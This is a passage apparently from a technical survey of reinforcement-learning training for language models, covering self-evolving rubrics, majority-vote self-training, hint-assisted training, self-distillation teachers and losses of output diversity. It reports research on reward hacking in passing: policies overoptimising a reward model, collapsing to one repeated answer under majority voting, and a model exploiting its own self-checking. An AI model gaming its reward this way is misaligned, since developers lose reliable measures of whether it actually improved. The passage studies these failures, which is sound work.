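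The policies scored as follows, averaged over 12 benchmarks. A *reward model* is a network trained on preferences to give each answer a single score.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 59.7% |
| Fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 66.7% |
| Fixed rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 67.5% |
| Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | 68.3% |
| EvoLM | 69.3% |

The reward model produced the worst policy even though it ranked a fixed set of answers far more accurately than EvoLM's rubrics did, scoring 86.4% on the RewardBench 2 test against their 46.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good. Accuracy on existing answers is evidently a poor guide to how well a standard works once a policy trains against it.

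EvoLM beats fixed rubrics on average, but its lead is narrow. Two programming tests account for all of its lead over the rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B, and it is slightly behind across the other ten tests. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended writing, EvoLM scored 42.2%, while the two sets of fixed rubrics produced 45.5% and 45.9%. A better rubric should matter most in open-ended writing, because a program can't check the answers.

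The trained rubrics did become more specific. The share of criteria that contained an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the rubric put 80% of the weight on the answer, 144. Even a small judge can reliably check an answer against a number. But the rubric writer has to solve the problem first, and if it makes a mistake, its rubric rewards the wrong answer.

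### DynamicRubric: ranked answers set the direction

In DynamicRubric, the rubric writer reads the policy's current answers before writing a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A frozen judge applies every criterion to every answer. The first part of the writer's reward is

R = Σ wₘ v̄ₘ (1 − v̄ₘ) / Σ wₘ

where wₘ is the weight of criterion m and v̄ₘ is the share of answers that meet it. In the ibuprofen example, the warning that all eight answers contain contributes 0. With equal weights, the list that four of them contain contributes 0.25 before averaging, the highest possible value. However, "does not end with a numbered list" would contribute 0.25 too. This reward measures whether a criterion splits the answers but not whether the better answers come out ahead.

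The second part supplies the direction using Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers for each prompt. The writer sees only the policy's current answers when it writes the rubric, which the program then applies to the ranked answers. The reward is higher when the rubric reproduces their order. A criterion favoring answers that end in lists would score poorly unless the higher-ranked answers also tended to end that way, so bias in the rankings can still carry over into the rubric.

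The results below are for Qwen3-8B on four tests of open-ended writing, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash grading the answers.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| 70B reward model | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rubrics from a 235B model | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric, 8B writer | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

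This is the strongest result for trained rubrics on open-ended tasks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of updating the 8B writer, because unlike the 235B writer, it had trained on ranked answers and had access to the policy's answers. Language models also graded the tests, and they may share preferences with the judge used in training. Still, the policies improved on mathematics, science and programming too, which suggests they learned more than a style that judges score highly.

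Removing the ranked answers lowered the rubrics' average accuracy on six preference tests only from 58.1% to 56.9%, while removing the reward for splitting answers lowered it to 52.7%. These figures measure one stage of rubric training, and the rubric writer began as a language model that already tends to describe good answers in its criteria. They don't show whether a policy and its rubric writer would drift away from good answers over many rounds without rankings.

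WeChat's search service fully deployed a model trained this way after comparing it with the previous model in live use. The developers report significant gains in searches and time spent but don't say how large they were. They also update the ranked answers as their aims change, so people outside the loop still set its direction.

### RACE: updating the rubric when it stops working

Chen and colleagues found that EvoLM's fixed schedule can let scores become uninformative. In their reproduction, the share of groups with identical scores stayed between 27% and 32% until step 800, then rose to 44% by step 1,000. Average performance on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8% to 61.0% between steps 500 and 1,000.

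When a group of answers receives nearly equal scores, the RACE method checks how similar the answers are. If they are close copies of each other, RACE attributes the equal scores to the policy and skips the group. If they differ, it attributes the equal scores to the rubric and saves the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a pair for rubric training. Training switches from answering to rubric writing when too many groups have uniformly high scores, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

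The rubric writer's reward is the new gap between the two saved answers divided by the old gap, limited to between −1 and 1. If the old rubric scored the answers 0.90 and 0.80 and the new one produces a gap of 0.08 in the same direction, the reward is 0.8. Reversing the order makes the reward negative. To earn a positive reward, the new rubric must therefore agree with the old one about which answer is better, on pairs the old rubric had trouble telling apart, and this can preserve old mistakes. Because the reward is capped at 1, a rubric earns full reward once its gap matches the old one, or reaches 0.05 if the old gap was smaller, so there is little incentive to separate the answers further.

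RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM, 71.0% for fixed GPT-4.1 rubrics and 63.5% for the Skywork reward model. The share of tied groups did not keep rising. RACE's lead is uncertain because Chen and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier reports, and RACE averaged only 71.4% with either of two alternative settings. The eight benchmarks also leave out HumanEval+, the programming test where EvoLM had its largest advantage.

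### When the majority answer is the standard

All three rubric methods keep a frozen judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics with no outside standard. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes 32 attempts at each problem, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. If 20 attempts at the base-b problem wrongly conclude that no base works, they earn the reward, and the attempts that reach the correct answer, 70, get nothing.

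Early gains were large, with accuracy on three separate competitions roughly doubling at its peak. On two of the three training sets, the method matched training with the real answers. On the third, the harder DAPO collection, it reached about 75% of the final performance achieved with real answers. Accuracy there peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model eventually wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward, because attempts that always give the same answer always agree with the majority.

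The problem extends beyond voting. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, and all five produced gains followed by decline. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, and rewarding low entropy made them repetitive. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

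They attribute the pattern to sharpening, in which training strengthens the answers the model already prefers. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three. Sharpening therefore helps when the model's first preference is right and reinforces the error when it is wrong. By itself, though, it doesn't explain why the model comes to give the same answer to different problems.

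### Why collapse depends on the number of problems

In 600 steps of majority-vote training, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple model in which each problem i has two possible answers. The model's preference between them is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is a bias shared by all problems, such as a habit of favouring one number, and λ is the strength of the shared bias. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, while v collects signal from every problem. Adding problems makes each one settle more slowly, which gives the shared bias longer to grow. Before the individual answers settle, the bias grows by a factor of about

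e^(λ²NG)

where G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If λ²G is 0.01, an invented value, the factor is 3.6 for 128 problems and 167 for 512. In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in when the exponent passes about 2.6, or a factor of about 13.

Under the theory, with three attempts per problem, the shared bias stops growing once the model gives its preferred answer about 79% of the time, so a model that starts above that level should not collapse. Ding tested the mechanism in a small neural network, where removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse again. Rewarding varied answers across problems stopped the drift to one answer, but another shared pattern then took over and accuracy still suffered.

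### What researchers have tried since

Shafayat and colleagues tested several remedies. Stopping early works if a small set of problems with known answers is used to detect when accuracy peaks, and 1% of the DAPO data was enough. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data. They also stored the untrained model's majority answers and used these as fixed labels. This made training much more stable, and it performed about as well as voting with the changing model. Both methods took their labels from majority votes, so keeping the labels fixed must have made the difference. However, the errors in the stored answers remain throughout training.

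*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later attempts to improve voting, including weighting votes by confidence, training a verifier alongside the policy, and bringing back an independent standard by checking answers with outside tools.

In *CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026), a different method from the prompt-editing COEVO, an 8B model invents and solves problems in fault diagnosis, medicine and law. A fixed program of expert-written rules checks the individual steps and can abstain when its rules don't cover one. After eight rounds on industrial faults, the model produced a fully correct chain of reasoning in 92.7% of test cases. This fell to 88.3% when a learned verifier replaced the rules, and to 78.8% when the model's own votes did.

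A simpler loop without the rule program rewarded only final answers. It peaked in the third round, and the share of steps that broke a rule then rose from 4.1% to 47.3%. Across the three fields, it raised the accuracy of final answers from 37.6% to 73.1%, but it raised the share of fully correct chains only from 26.3% to 32.2%. Final-answer accuracy alone can therefore overstate how much a loop improves a model's reasoning.

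### Does a loop need an outside anchor?

The experiments suggest that a lasting loop needs an anchor, a source of judgement that training can't reshape to suit the policy. The anchor must stay fixed and contain information the policy lacks. The stored majority answers meet only the first condition. They prevented collapse but left the untrained model's mistakes in place. An anchor must also be hard to exploit. The Skywork reward model stayed fixed and drew on outside preferences, yet EvoLM's policy did worst when trained against it.

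The industrial rule program in CoEvo took 40 hours of expert work, but such a program doesn't have to cover everything, since training with only half of its coverage still gave 85.6% correct chains. In DynamicRubric, ranked answers give a direction while the criteria change. This seems a sensible division for tasks without exact answers.

EvoLM and RACE go furthest in removing outside judgement from rubric training, but both still use a frozen judge and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Their main comparisons stop after 500 policy updates. Majority-vote training also appeared to work for its first 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, so these runs are too short to show that the rubrics would keep improving the policy.

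None of these experiments has removed every outside anchor and shown lasting improvement. The closest is a test by He and colleagues on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes an expression and then judges whether it is correct, and that verdict is the reward. The accuracy of its verdicts dropped around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned 1.7B model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

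The checker in this test changes along with the policy, and the reward doesn't rely on a frozen judge or stored labels. But the target is given in the puzzle, and training can't change the value of an arithmetic expression. He et al. class the reward as external for that reason. A question about ibuprofen includes nothing a model could use to check its own advice in the same way.

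## Why do the gains stall?

Hint-assisted training can stop improving a model even when the verifier is always correct. The model's accuracy without hints levels off or falls, often while it still earns rewards in training. Several faults cause this, and fixing one does little for the others.

### Training comes to favour solving with hints

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, a hint restores the mixed results that GRPO needs. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teach to Learn* that hinted groups keep supplying large advantages throughout training, so the updates can mostly improve the model's ability to solve problems with a hint. They call this *hinted reward shift*. In September 2026 they published a method for limiting it, HATCH (Hint-Annealed Self-Teaching).

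On Qwen3-8B, hinted rollouts had average advantages at least as large as those of unhinted rollouts. During the first 50 steps, the gradients from the two kinds of rollout were often nearly perpendicular. When they are exactly perpendicular, a small update from hinted rollouts makes the model better at using the hint but leaves its performance without the hint unchanged.

But chance alone would also produce right angles. Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and the noise in small batches brings real gradients closer to perpendicular too. The hinted rollouts also come from problems the model failed, while the informative unhinted ones come from other problems. Wang, Li and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, which is the angle between two batches of unhinted problems.

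Their experiment with the number of hints is more convincing. When each failed problem got several hints, each with its own group of rollouts, accuracy without hints rose faster at first but then declined. With one hint per problem, it rose more slowly but kept rising.

*ADHint* reports a more extreme case, in which hinted and unhinted attempts at a problem shared one GRPO group. The reward of the hinted attempts climbed steadily while that of the unhinted attempts collapsed. If one of four unhinted attempts and three of four hinted ones succeed, the mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages then sum to −2 for the unhinted attempts and +2 for the hinted ones. ADHint corrects this by multiplying the advantage of each success by the mean reward of the whole group divided by the mean reward of its own subgroup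 (hinted or unhinted). It multiplies the advantage of each failure by the inverse of that ratio.

| Attempt | Shared group | ADHint |
|---|---|---|
| Unhinted success | +1 | +2 |
| Unhinted failure | −1 | −0.5 |
| Hinted success | +1 | +0.67 |
| Hinted failure | −1 | −1.5 |

Both kinds of attempt now add up to +0.5.

Training with hints doesn't always weaken a model's ability to solve problems without them. P²O's model seemed to become dependent on its templates, but SAGE gained five points with a hint in every prompt. This may be because the model had never solved those problems, so unhinted attempts offered little training signal for the hints to displace.

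### HATCH's weighting of hinted rollouts

HATCH multiplies the advantages of hinted rollouts by a weight that shrinks as unhinted rollouts become informative. Let F be the share of problems on which every unhinted attempt fails and M the share with mixed results, both smoothed over recent steps. The weight is

w = κ ( F / (F + M) )^γ

limited to between 0 and 1. The constant κ sets the overall strength, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls. Of the three values of γ that Wang, Li and colleagues tried, 5 worked best.

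With κ = 1, the weight is 0.75⁵, or 0.24, when the model fails every attempt on 60% of problems and gets mixed results on 20%. If it later fails every attempt on only 20% and gets mixed results on 60%, the weight drops to 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. The formula excludes problems the model solves on every attempt, so the weight can rise again late in training. For example, it is 0.03 when the model fails every attempt on 10% of problems, gets mixed results on 10% and always solves the rest.

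The table shows average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks without hints, over three runs.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.5% | 32.2% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 5.4% | 36.4% | 47.6% |
| QuestA | 6.1% | 37.0% | 49.1% |
| HiLL | 5.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| HATCH | 7.1% | 40.0% | 53.8% |

HATCH leads the best earlier hint method by 1.02, 2.84 and 4.32 points. The leads on the two Qwen models are probably real, because the standard deviation across runs was at most 0.8 points and the checkpoints to test were chosen using a separate set of 200 problems. Unlike plain GRPO, HATCH makes 32 extra attempts at each failed problem. It reached every accuracy level up to about 49% in fewer GPU-hours than HiLL.

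With a constant weight, HATCH scored 45.0% on Qwen3-8B, which was worse than training without hints. HiLL has no such weight and still beat GRPO, perhaps because it trains on attempts from only one hint per problem, while HATCH uses attempts from all four. With an adaptive weight, extra hints helped HATCH. By step 220, runs with two or four hints per problem had reached about 51%, while the run with one hint was near 44%.

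### One model that both writes hints and solves tasks

In HATCH, the model being trained also writes the hints, and training rewards it for hints that help. Wang, Li and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients for writing hints and for solving problems. It hovered around 90° and often exceeded it, so learning to write hints often undid some of the progress on solving. Xia and colleagues avoid this conflict in HiLL by training a second model to write the hints.

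HATCH keeps a single model and removes the conflicting part of the update, a technique called *gradient projection*. Suppose the model had only two parameters, the solving update were g = (2, 0) and the hint-writing update were h = (−1, 2). Added together they give (1, 2), so half of the movement towards better solving is lost. The dot product of g and h is −2, and a negative value signals a conflict. HATCH then subtracts the part of h that points against g:

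h − (h · g / |g|²) g = (−1, 2) + ½ (2, 0) = (0, 2)

The combined update is now (2, 2). The model learns as much about solving as it would without the hint-writing update, and still learns something about writing hints. If h had been (1, 2), the dot product would have been positive, so HATCH would have left h unchanged.

On Qwen3-8B, HATCH scored 50.2% when the model wrote hints but wasn't trained to write them, 51.9% with that training but no projection, and 53.8% with both. Without the projection, the conflict therefore removed about half of the gain that learning to write hints could provide. The projection protects the solving update, but that update includes hinted solving, weighted as above, so early in training the projection partly protects the wrong skill.

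### Hints that shrink on the wrong schedule

ADHint trains a model with hints taken from the start of another reasoning model's solutions. One test run shortened the hints as training went on, regardless of how well the model was doing. Entropy fell quickly at first, then rose sharply as the hints shrank, and training collapsed. The proposed explanation is that the model had memorised surface patterns in the hints and struggled without them.

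ADHint instead sets the length from the model's current results. If r̄ is the mean reward of the unhinted attempts at a problem, the share of the solution that the model gets is

share = s_max (1 − r̄) + noise

If the maximum share s_max is 0.8 (an invented value) and there is no noise, the model gets 60% of the solution to a problem it solves in two of eight attempts, and 20% for one it solves in six of eight. Entropy then settled. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, ADHint averaged 58.6% with a 7B model, compared with 56.5% for GRPO. Three earlier methods that use solution openings as hints scored between 25.6% and 51.8%. Either such hints are easy to misuse, or those methods were poorly tuned for these models.

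The schedule may not fully explain the collapse. ADHint also trains the model to reproduce the hint text, and in another run entropy spiked when failed attempts were allowed to lower the probability of that text. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a partly time-based schedule on a large model, with hints that shrink at each training iteration and are adjusted for how often the model solved the problem before reinforcement learning. It reports consistent improvements and mentions no trouble with the schedule.

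HATCH makes a cleaner comparison by changing only the weight on hinted rollouts. Qwen3-8B reached 48.3% accuracy when the weight fell linearly, 51.3% when it fell exponentially in stages, and 53.8% when it was based on current results.

Hint schedules that adapt to the model can also stall. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) tested AdaBack, an earlier method that gives less help after a success and more after a failure. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 128 problems that it had failed 64 times in a row. The share of practice without hints rose to about 40% by step 800 and then stopped rising, because the method settles at the level of help where the model sometimes succeeds.

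Their alternative can only reduce the amount of help. For each problem, the program keeps a limit on how many solution steps it may reveal, and picks the number to reveal at random between zero and that limit. When at least half of the attempts succeed with fewer steps than the limit, the lower number becomes the new limit. Failure leaves the limit unchanged, because a model that fails with little help may succeed later in training. With a limit of nine steps, one practice session in ten has no hint, and with a limit of three, one in four. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose to 47.3%, compared with 45.8% for AdaBack and 44.3% for GRPO on the full set of 2,000 problems. The lead over AdaBack is small, but it was similar with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

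### A self-teacher that stands still or follows too closely

On-policy self-distillation keeps the hint out of the student's prompt, so it stalls for a different reason. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, its predictions with the hint are a fixed target. Once the student matches them without the hint, the loss is close to zero and the student has nothing left to learn from the teacher.

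The usual remedy is to let the teacher's weights θ_T follow the student's weights θ_S after each step:

θ_T ← (1 − α) θ_T + α θ_S

At α = 0 the teacher is frozen, and at α = 1 it is always a copy of the current student. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses α = 0.05, which averages over roughly the last 20 updates. The paper explains that a teacher that follows the student quickly is less independent of it, while one that follows slowly is out of date.

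In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (September 2026), Zuin, Huet and colleagues measured this trade-off in 1,200 training runs. They taught five tasks to Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B, with a full reference response in the teacher's prompt. *Acquisition* is the accuracy a model gains on the new task, and *retention* is the change in its accuracy on five general benchmarks. Two of the tasks conflict with the models' earlier training. In one, the reference solutions use base 9 with no indication that they do, so 7 + 5 is written as 13.

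The table shows the median difference in acquisition from a frozen teacher, in percentage points.

| Task and model | α = 0.02 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen | +2.5 | −2.4 | −18.8 | −51.7 |
| Base-9 arithmetic, Qwen | +3.9 | +9.0 | +18.4 | +21.6 |
| All five tasks, Qwen | +4.0 | +6.4 | +6.8 | +6.1 |
| All five tasks, Ministral | +4.9 | +9.0 | +5.8 | −11.9 |

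A teacher that slowly follows the student usually helps, but the best rate depends on the task and the model. That could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether to freeze the teacher. Across all tasks, following the student reduced Qwen's retention by less than half a point at every rate. For Ministral, the loss grew to 3.3 points at the fastest rate.

A moving teacher seems to amplify behaviour that the hint already brings out a little. On the base-9 task, Zuin and colleagues measured what share of the written calculations were correct in base 9, leaving out those that don't reveal the base. With the reference in its prompt, the original Qwen model used base 9 in only 18% of them. A student trained with a frozen teacher did so 7% of the time, and one trained with a teacher that followed the student (α = 0.05) did so 89% of the time. A small shift in the student probably moved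 the teacher, which then pulled the student further. When the teacher's prompt contained only the final answer, the original model never used base 9, the students stayed at 3% or below, and having the teacher follow the student no longer helped.

The same runs also varied the source of the rollouts and the direction of the KL divergence. Using the teacher's rollouts added a median of eight points on the two contradictory tasks and little on the others. The direction of the KL divergence had the least effect on acquisition. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference responses produced the most learning in eight of the ten combinations of task and model, but in those eight it reduced retention by 3 to 21 points.

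The feedback that spreads base 9 can also spread errors, much as majority voting reinforced a model's shared biases. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions for 300 steps with different teachers:

| Teacher | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen from the start | – | 72.5% |
| Moving average, α = 0.04 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
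| Copied from the student every 50 steps | 74.4% | 0% |
| Copied only after progress | 80.9% | 80.6% |

Copying the student into the teacher every 50 steps had worked best in 100-step runs. In the longer run, the copy at step 150 happened to be made while the student's entropy was high, and accuracy fell to zero at step 189. This schedule collapsed with all three random seeds. The moving average never collapsed, but entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0 as the student's drift accumulated in the teacher. According to Robert and Qader, collapses in this family of methods appear only after several hundred steps, so short experiments miss them.

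The last row shows the remedy that Guo and colleagues propose. It copies the student into the teacher only if enough steps have passed, recent reward exceeds the level at the previous copy by a set margin, and the longest answers aren't much longer than the average. The teacher changed at steps 45, 85 and 130 and then stayed frozen, yet test accuracy still rose from 75.2% to 80.6%. A frozen teacher can evidently stay useful for a long time if it starts from a good copy. Most of the remedy's advantage over the moving average comes from avoiding the later decline, since the best scores of the two runs are only about a point apart and saving the best checkpoint of the moving-average run would have given nearly the same accuracy.

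### When no available hint leads to a success

The methods that learn from rewards need at least one success with a hint. Otherwise advantage collapse simply returns in the hinted groups.

Zhu and Han show how often this happens. Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, more than three quarters of the 147 still had no success in eight attempts. The researchers then had the larger model DeepSeek-V3.2 write step-by-step solutions, and showed the untrained Qwen model part or all of each one:

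| Share of the solution shown | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

Even with DeepSeek's complete solution, the small model failed on about 21 of the 147 problems. DeepSeek's answer was wrong on 11 of the 147, so the small model failed on at least ten or so problems where the solution it was given reached the right answer.

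A trainer can at least stop useless hints from doing damage. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* keeps a hinted attempt only if it scores higher than every unhinted attempt at the same problem, but that leaves nothing to train on when all the attempts fail, hinted and unhinted. Self-distillation can work without a successful attempt, provided the model can follow the solution. If it can't, the trainer can give a clearer explanation, have the model practice the prior skill it lacks, or wait until the model is stronger. Evidence that waiting helps is limited. In Zhu and Han's GRPO run, about a quarter of the 147 problems became solvable within 400 steps, and hardly any did after that.

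### Telling the causes apart

A flat benchmark score fits all of these explanations. A trainer can narrow them down by testing the model with and without hints on the same held-out problems, and by tracking how many unhinted groups fail completely, are mixed, or succeed completely. If nearly all of them succeed, the model has probably just run out of difficult problems. The remaining causes should look different from one another:

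| Cause | Likely signs | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours hints | Accuracy rises with hints but not without them | Lower the weight of hinted rollouts |
| Writing hints conflicts with solving | The two gradients often point in opposing directions | Stop training the hint writing |
| Hints shrink too fast | Hinted groups start failing and entropy jumps after each cut | Restore the previous hint length |
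| Hints stay too long | Hinted groups nearly all succeed | Shorten the hints |
| Frozen teacher has nothing left to offer | The student alone does as well as the teacher does with the hint | Copy the student into the teacher once |
| Moving teacher carries errors forward | Entropy and the longest answers grow while reward stays flat | Go back to an earlier teacher and freeze it |
| No usable hint | Attempts fail at every level of help | Check the solutions and explain them differently |

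Some of these signs can have more than one cause. Rising entropy can come from the hint schedule or from the teacher. A small KL divergence between teacher and student can mean that the student has caught up, or that the teacher has been following it too closely. Guo and colleagues therefore track the divergence over time. After a healthy copy, it spikes briefly while the student adjusts to the new target. If the teacher is absorbing errors, there is no spike and entropy rises slowly. The longest answers can give an earlier warning. In a run that copied the student every two steps, they began to get longer about 12 steps before the average length jumped.

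The most direct test is to return to a checkpoint from just before the stall and start several branches, each with one of the changes in the table. The change that restores progress without hints points to the cause. The branches need to run long enough to show delayed effects, since the collapse in the chemistry run came 39 steps after the bad copy.

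## Why can a model succeed more often yet find fewer kinds of solution?

A model's average accuracy can rise while the range of solutions it finds shrinks. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) trained two models on multiple-choice science questions, using either GRPO or SDPO-style self-distillation. In the self-distillation runs, the teacher saw one of the student's correct attempts as a demonstration. A variant used three teachers, each with a different correct attempt. The table shows averages over four subjects and three runs.

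| Training | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 | Olmo-3-7B, pass@1 | Olmo-3-7B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Self-distillation, one teacher | 72.7% | 78.7% | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Self-distillation, three teachers | 73.4% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 75.3% |

The self-distilled models do better with one attempt per question (pass@1), but with sixteen (pass@16) they trail by about 5 points on Qwen and 9 on Olmo. Robert and Qader present the Qwen figures as before and after self-distillation, but 71.9% and 83.6% are the GRPO model's scores. The pass@1 difference on Qwen is small enough that it could be due to chance, so the lower pass@16 is the firmer result.

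A small example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a model has two methods, A and B, and never makes a mistake with either. It uses A on 80% of its attempts and B on 20%. Out of ten problems, nine can be solved only with A and one only with B. The model's pass@1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and its pass@16 is above 99%, because sixteen attempts almost always include both methods. If training makes the model use A every time, pass@1 rises to 90%, but pass@16 falls to 90% because the model never uses the method that the tenth problem needs.

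As with NuRL's GPQA scores, the questions are multiple choice, so some of what the self-distilled models lost may have been lucky guesses. A second experiment avoids this problem by having Qwen3-1.7B find a path through a graph. Four chains of words lead out from a central point, each made up of one kind of word, such as birds or fruits. Two chains lead to a target and two to decoys. During training, some routes to a target were shorter than others, so the model could earn reward by always taking the shorter ones. The self-distilled model did well on similar graphs and had the best pass@1 on larger ones. But when Nicolicioiu and colleagues cut a link on the way to a target, the self-distilled model solved essentially nothing. It also used fewer kinds of chain across 64 attempts than the GRPO models did.

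### Why token entropy does not reveal it

Token entropy is usually an average over a whole answer, and most tokens have little to do with the choice of method. Suppose a model picks between methods A and B with equal probability at the first token and then writes a fixed solution of 200 tokens. The first token has an entropy of 0.69 and the rest have none, so the average is 0.003. Another model always uses A but picks between two equally likely synonyms at 20 positions in an answer of the same length. Its average entropy is 0.069, about twenty times higher, even though it uses only one method.

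In the science experiment, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16. On the graphs, entropy was nearly the same for ordinary GRPO and a version with an extra reward for using different chains, although the extra reward clearly increased the variety of routes.

Pass@k can also miss a loss of variety. If either method could solve all ten problems in the example, the model could stop using B without any change in pass@k. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that pass@k depends only on the success rate for each problem. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct answers. Both versions had a pass@32 of about 97%, but the share of distinct three-word sequences in correct solutions was 15% lower after GRPO than after fine-tuning.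 This measures wording, so it doesn't show that the GRPO model knew fewer methods.

### How a solution in the prompt suppresses doubt

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, trace the problem to the teacher's signal for each token. If c is the solution that only the teacher sees, the signal for token yₜ is

uₜ = log [ π(yₜ | x, c, y₍<t₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ]

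The per-token advantage in self-distillation is the *pointwise mutual information* between the token and the solution, given the problem and the text so far. It is positive if the solution makes the token more likely and negative if the solution makes the token less likely.

Suppose the student has reached b + 7 in the base-b problem and could continue with "so" or with "wait". The probabilities are invented.

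| Token | Without the solution | With the solution | uₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.40 | 0.80 | ln 2 = +0.69 |
| wait | 0.20 | 0.02 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 |

Training the student towards the teacher makes "so" more likely and "wait" much less likely. The teacher rarely needs to stop and reconsider because it has the derivation in its prompt. The student works without the derivation, and "wait" may be how it starts to correct a mistake.

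Shen and colleagues examined attempts by a 4B Qwen3 model on AIME 2025. They found that showing the teacher the solution raised the probability of words such as "given" and "holds" and lowered that of "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", in some places by more than 20 nats. The formula holds for any text the teacher sees. It describes what the training rewards, but does not show whether losing the words of doubt does any harm.

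### Does losing the words of doubt lower accuracy?

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten such words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in answers to 100 mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length.

| What the prompt contains | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
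|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its long reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers account for much of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8, but the rate also drops from 14 to about 5 per thousand tokens.

Training the model with SDPO on a large mathematics collection, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt, lowered its accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, two competitions outside the training data. Removing the long reasoning from the solution made the drop smaller, but the model still did worse than before training. Training with GRPO raised the model's AIME score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

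To test whether the missing words were a cause, Kim and colleagues went back to GRPO and penalised the ten words directly. They capped the advantage of each occurrence at −0.5, even in correct attempts. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that the words, or at least the checking they introduce, matter. A control run that penalised ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would make the evidence stronger, because penalising parts of correct solutions could do harm by itself.

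An earlier test also supports this. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), four models all scored lower on AIME 2024 after training on 800 of their own solutions, written without expressions of doubt. The DeepSeek model's score fell from 50% to 30%, but two of the other models each got only two fewer questions right.

Despite the usefulness of doubt, SDPO improved results in chemistry and programming while shortening answers. Kim and colleagues think this is because the tasks varied little. The chemistry set has only six types of question, and the programming experiment tested the model on its training problems. To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell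 behind GRPO even on the training problems. On separate mathematics tests, the model scored below its starting level after SDPO, and the smallest training sets did the most damage. A model that practises a few familiar tasks can evidently stop checking its work without losing reward, and its performance suffers only on unfamiliar problems.

### The loss grows when the model can reason for longer

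The thinking models that lost up to 17% of their accuracy, mentioned earlier, come from Kaur, Ri and colleagues, in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They gave the teacher a full solution and allowed answers of up to 38,912 tokens in tests. These are the averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025:
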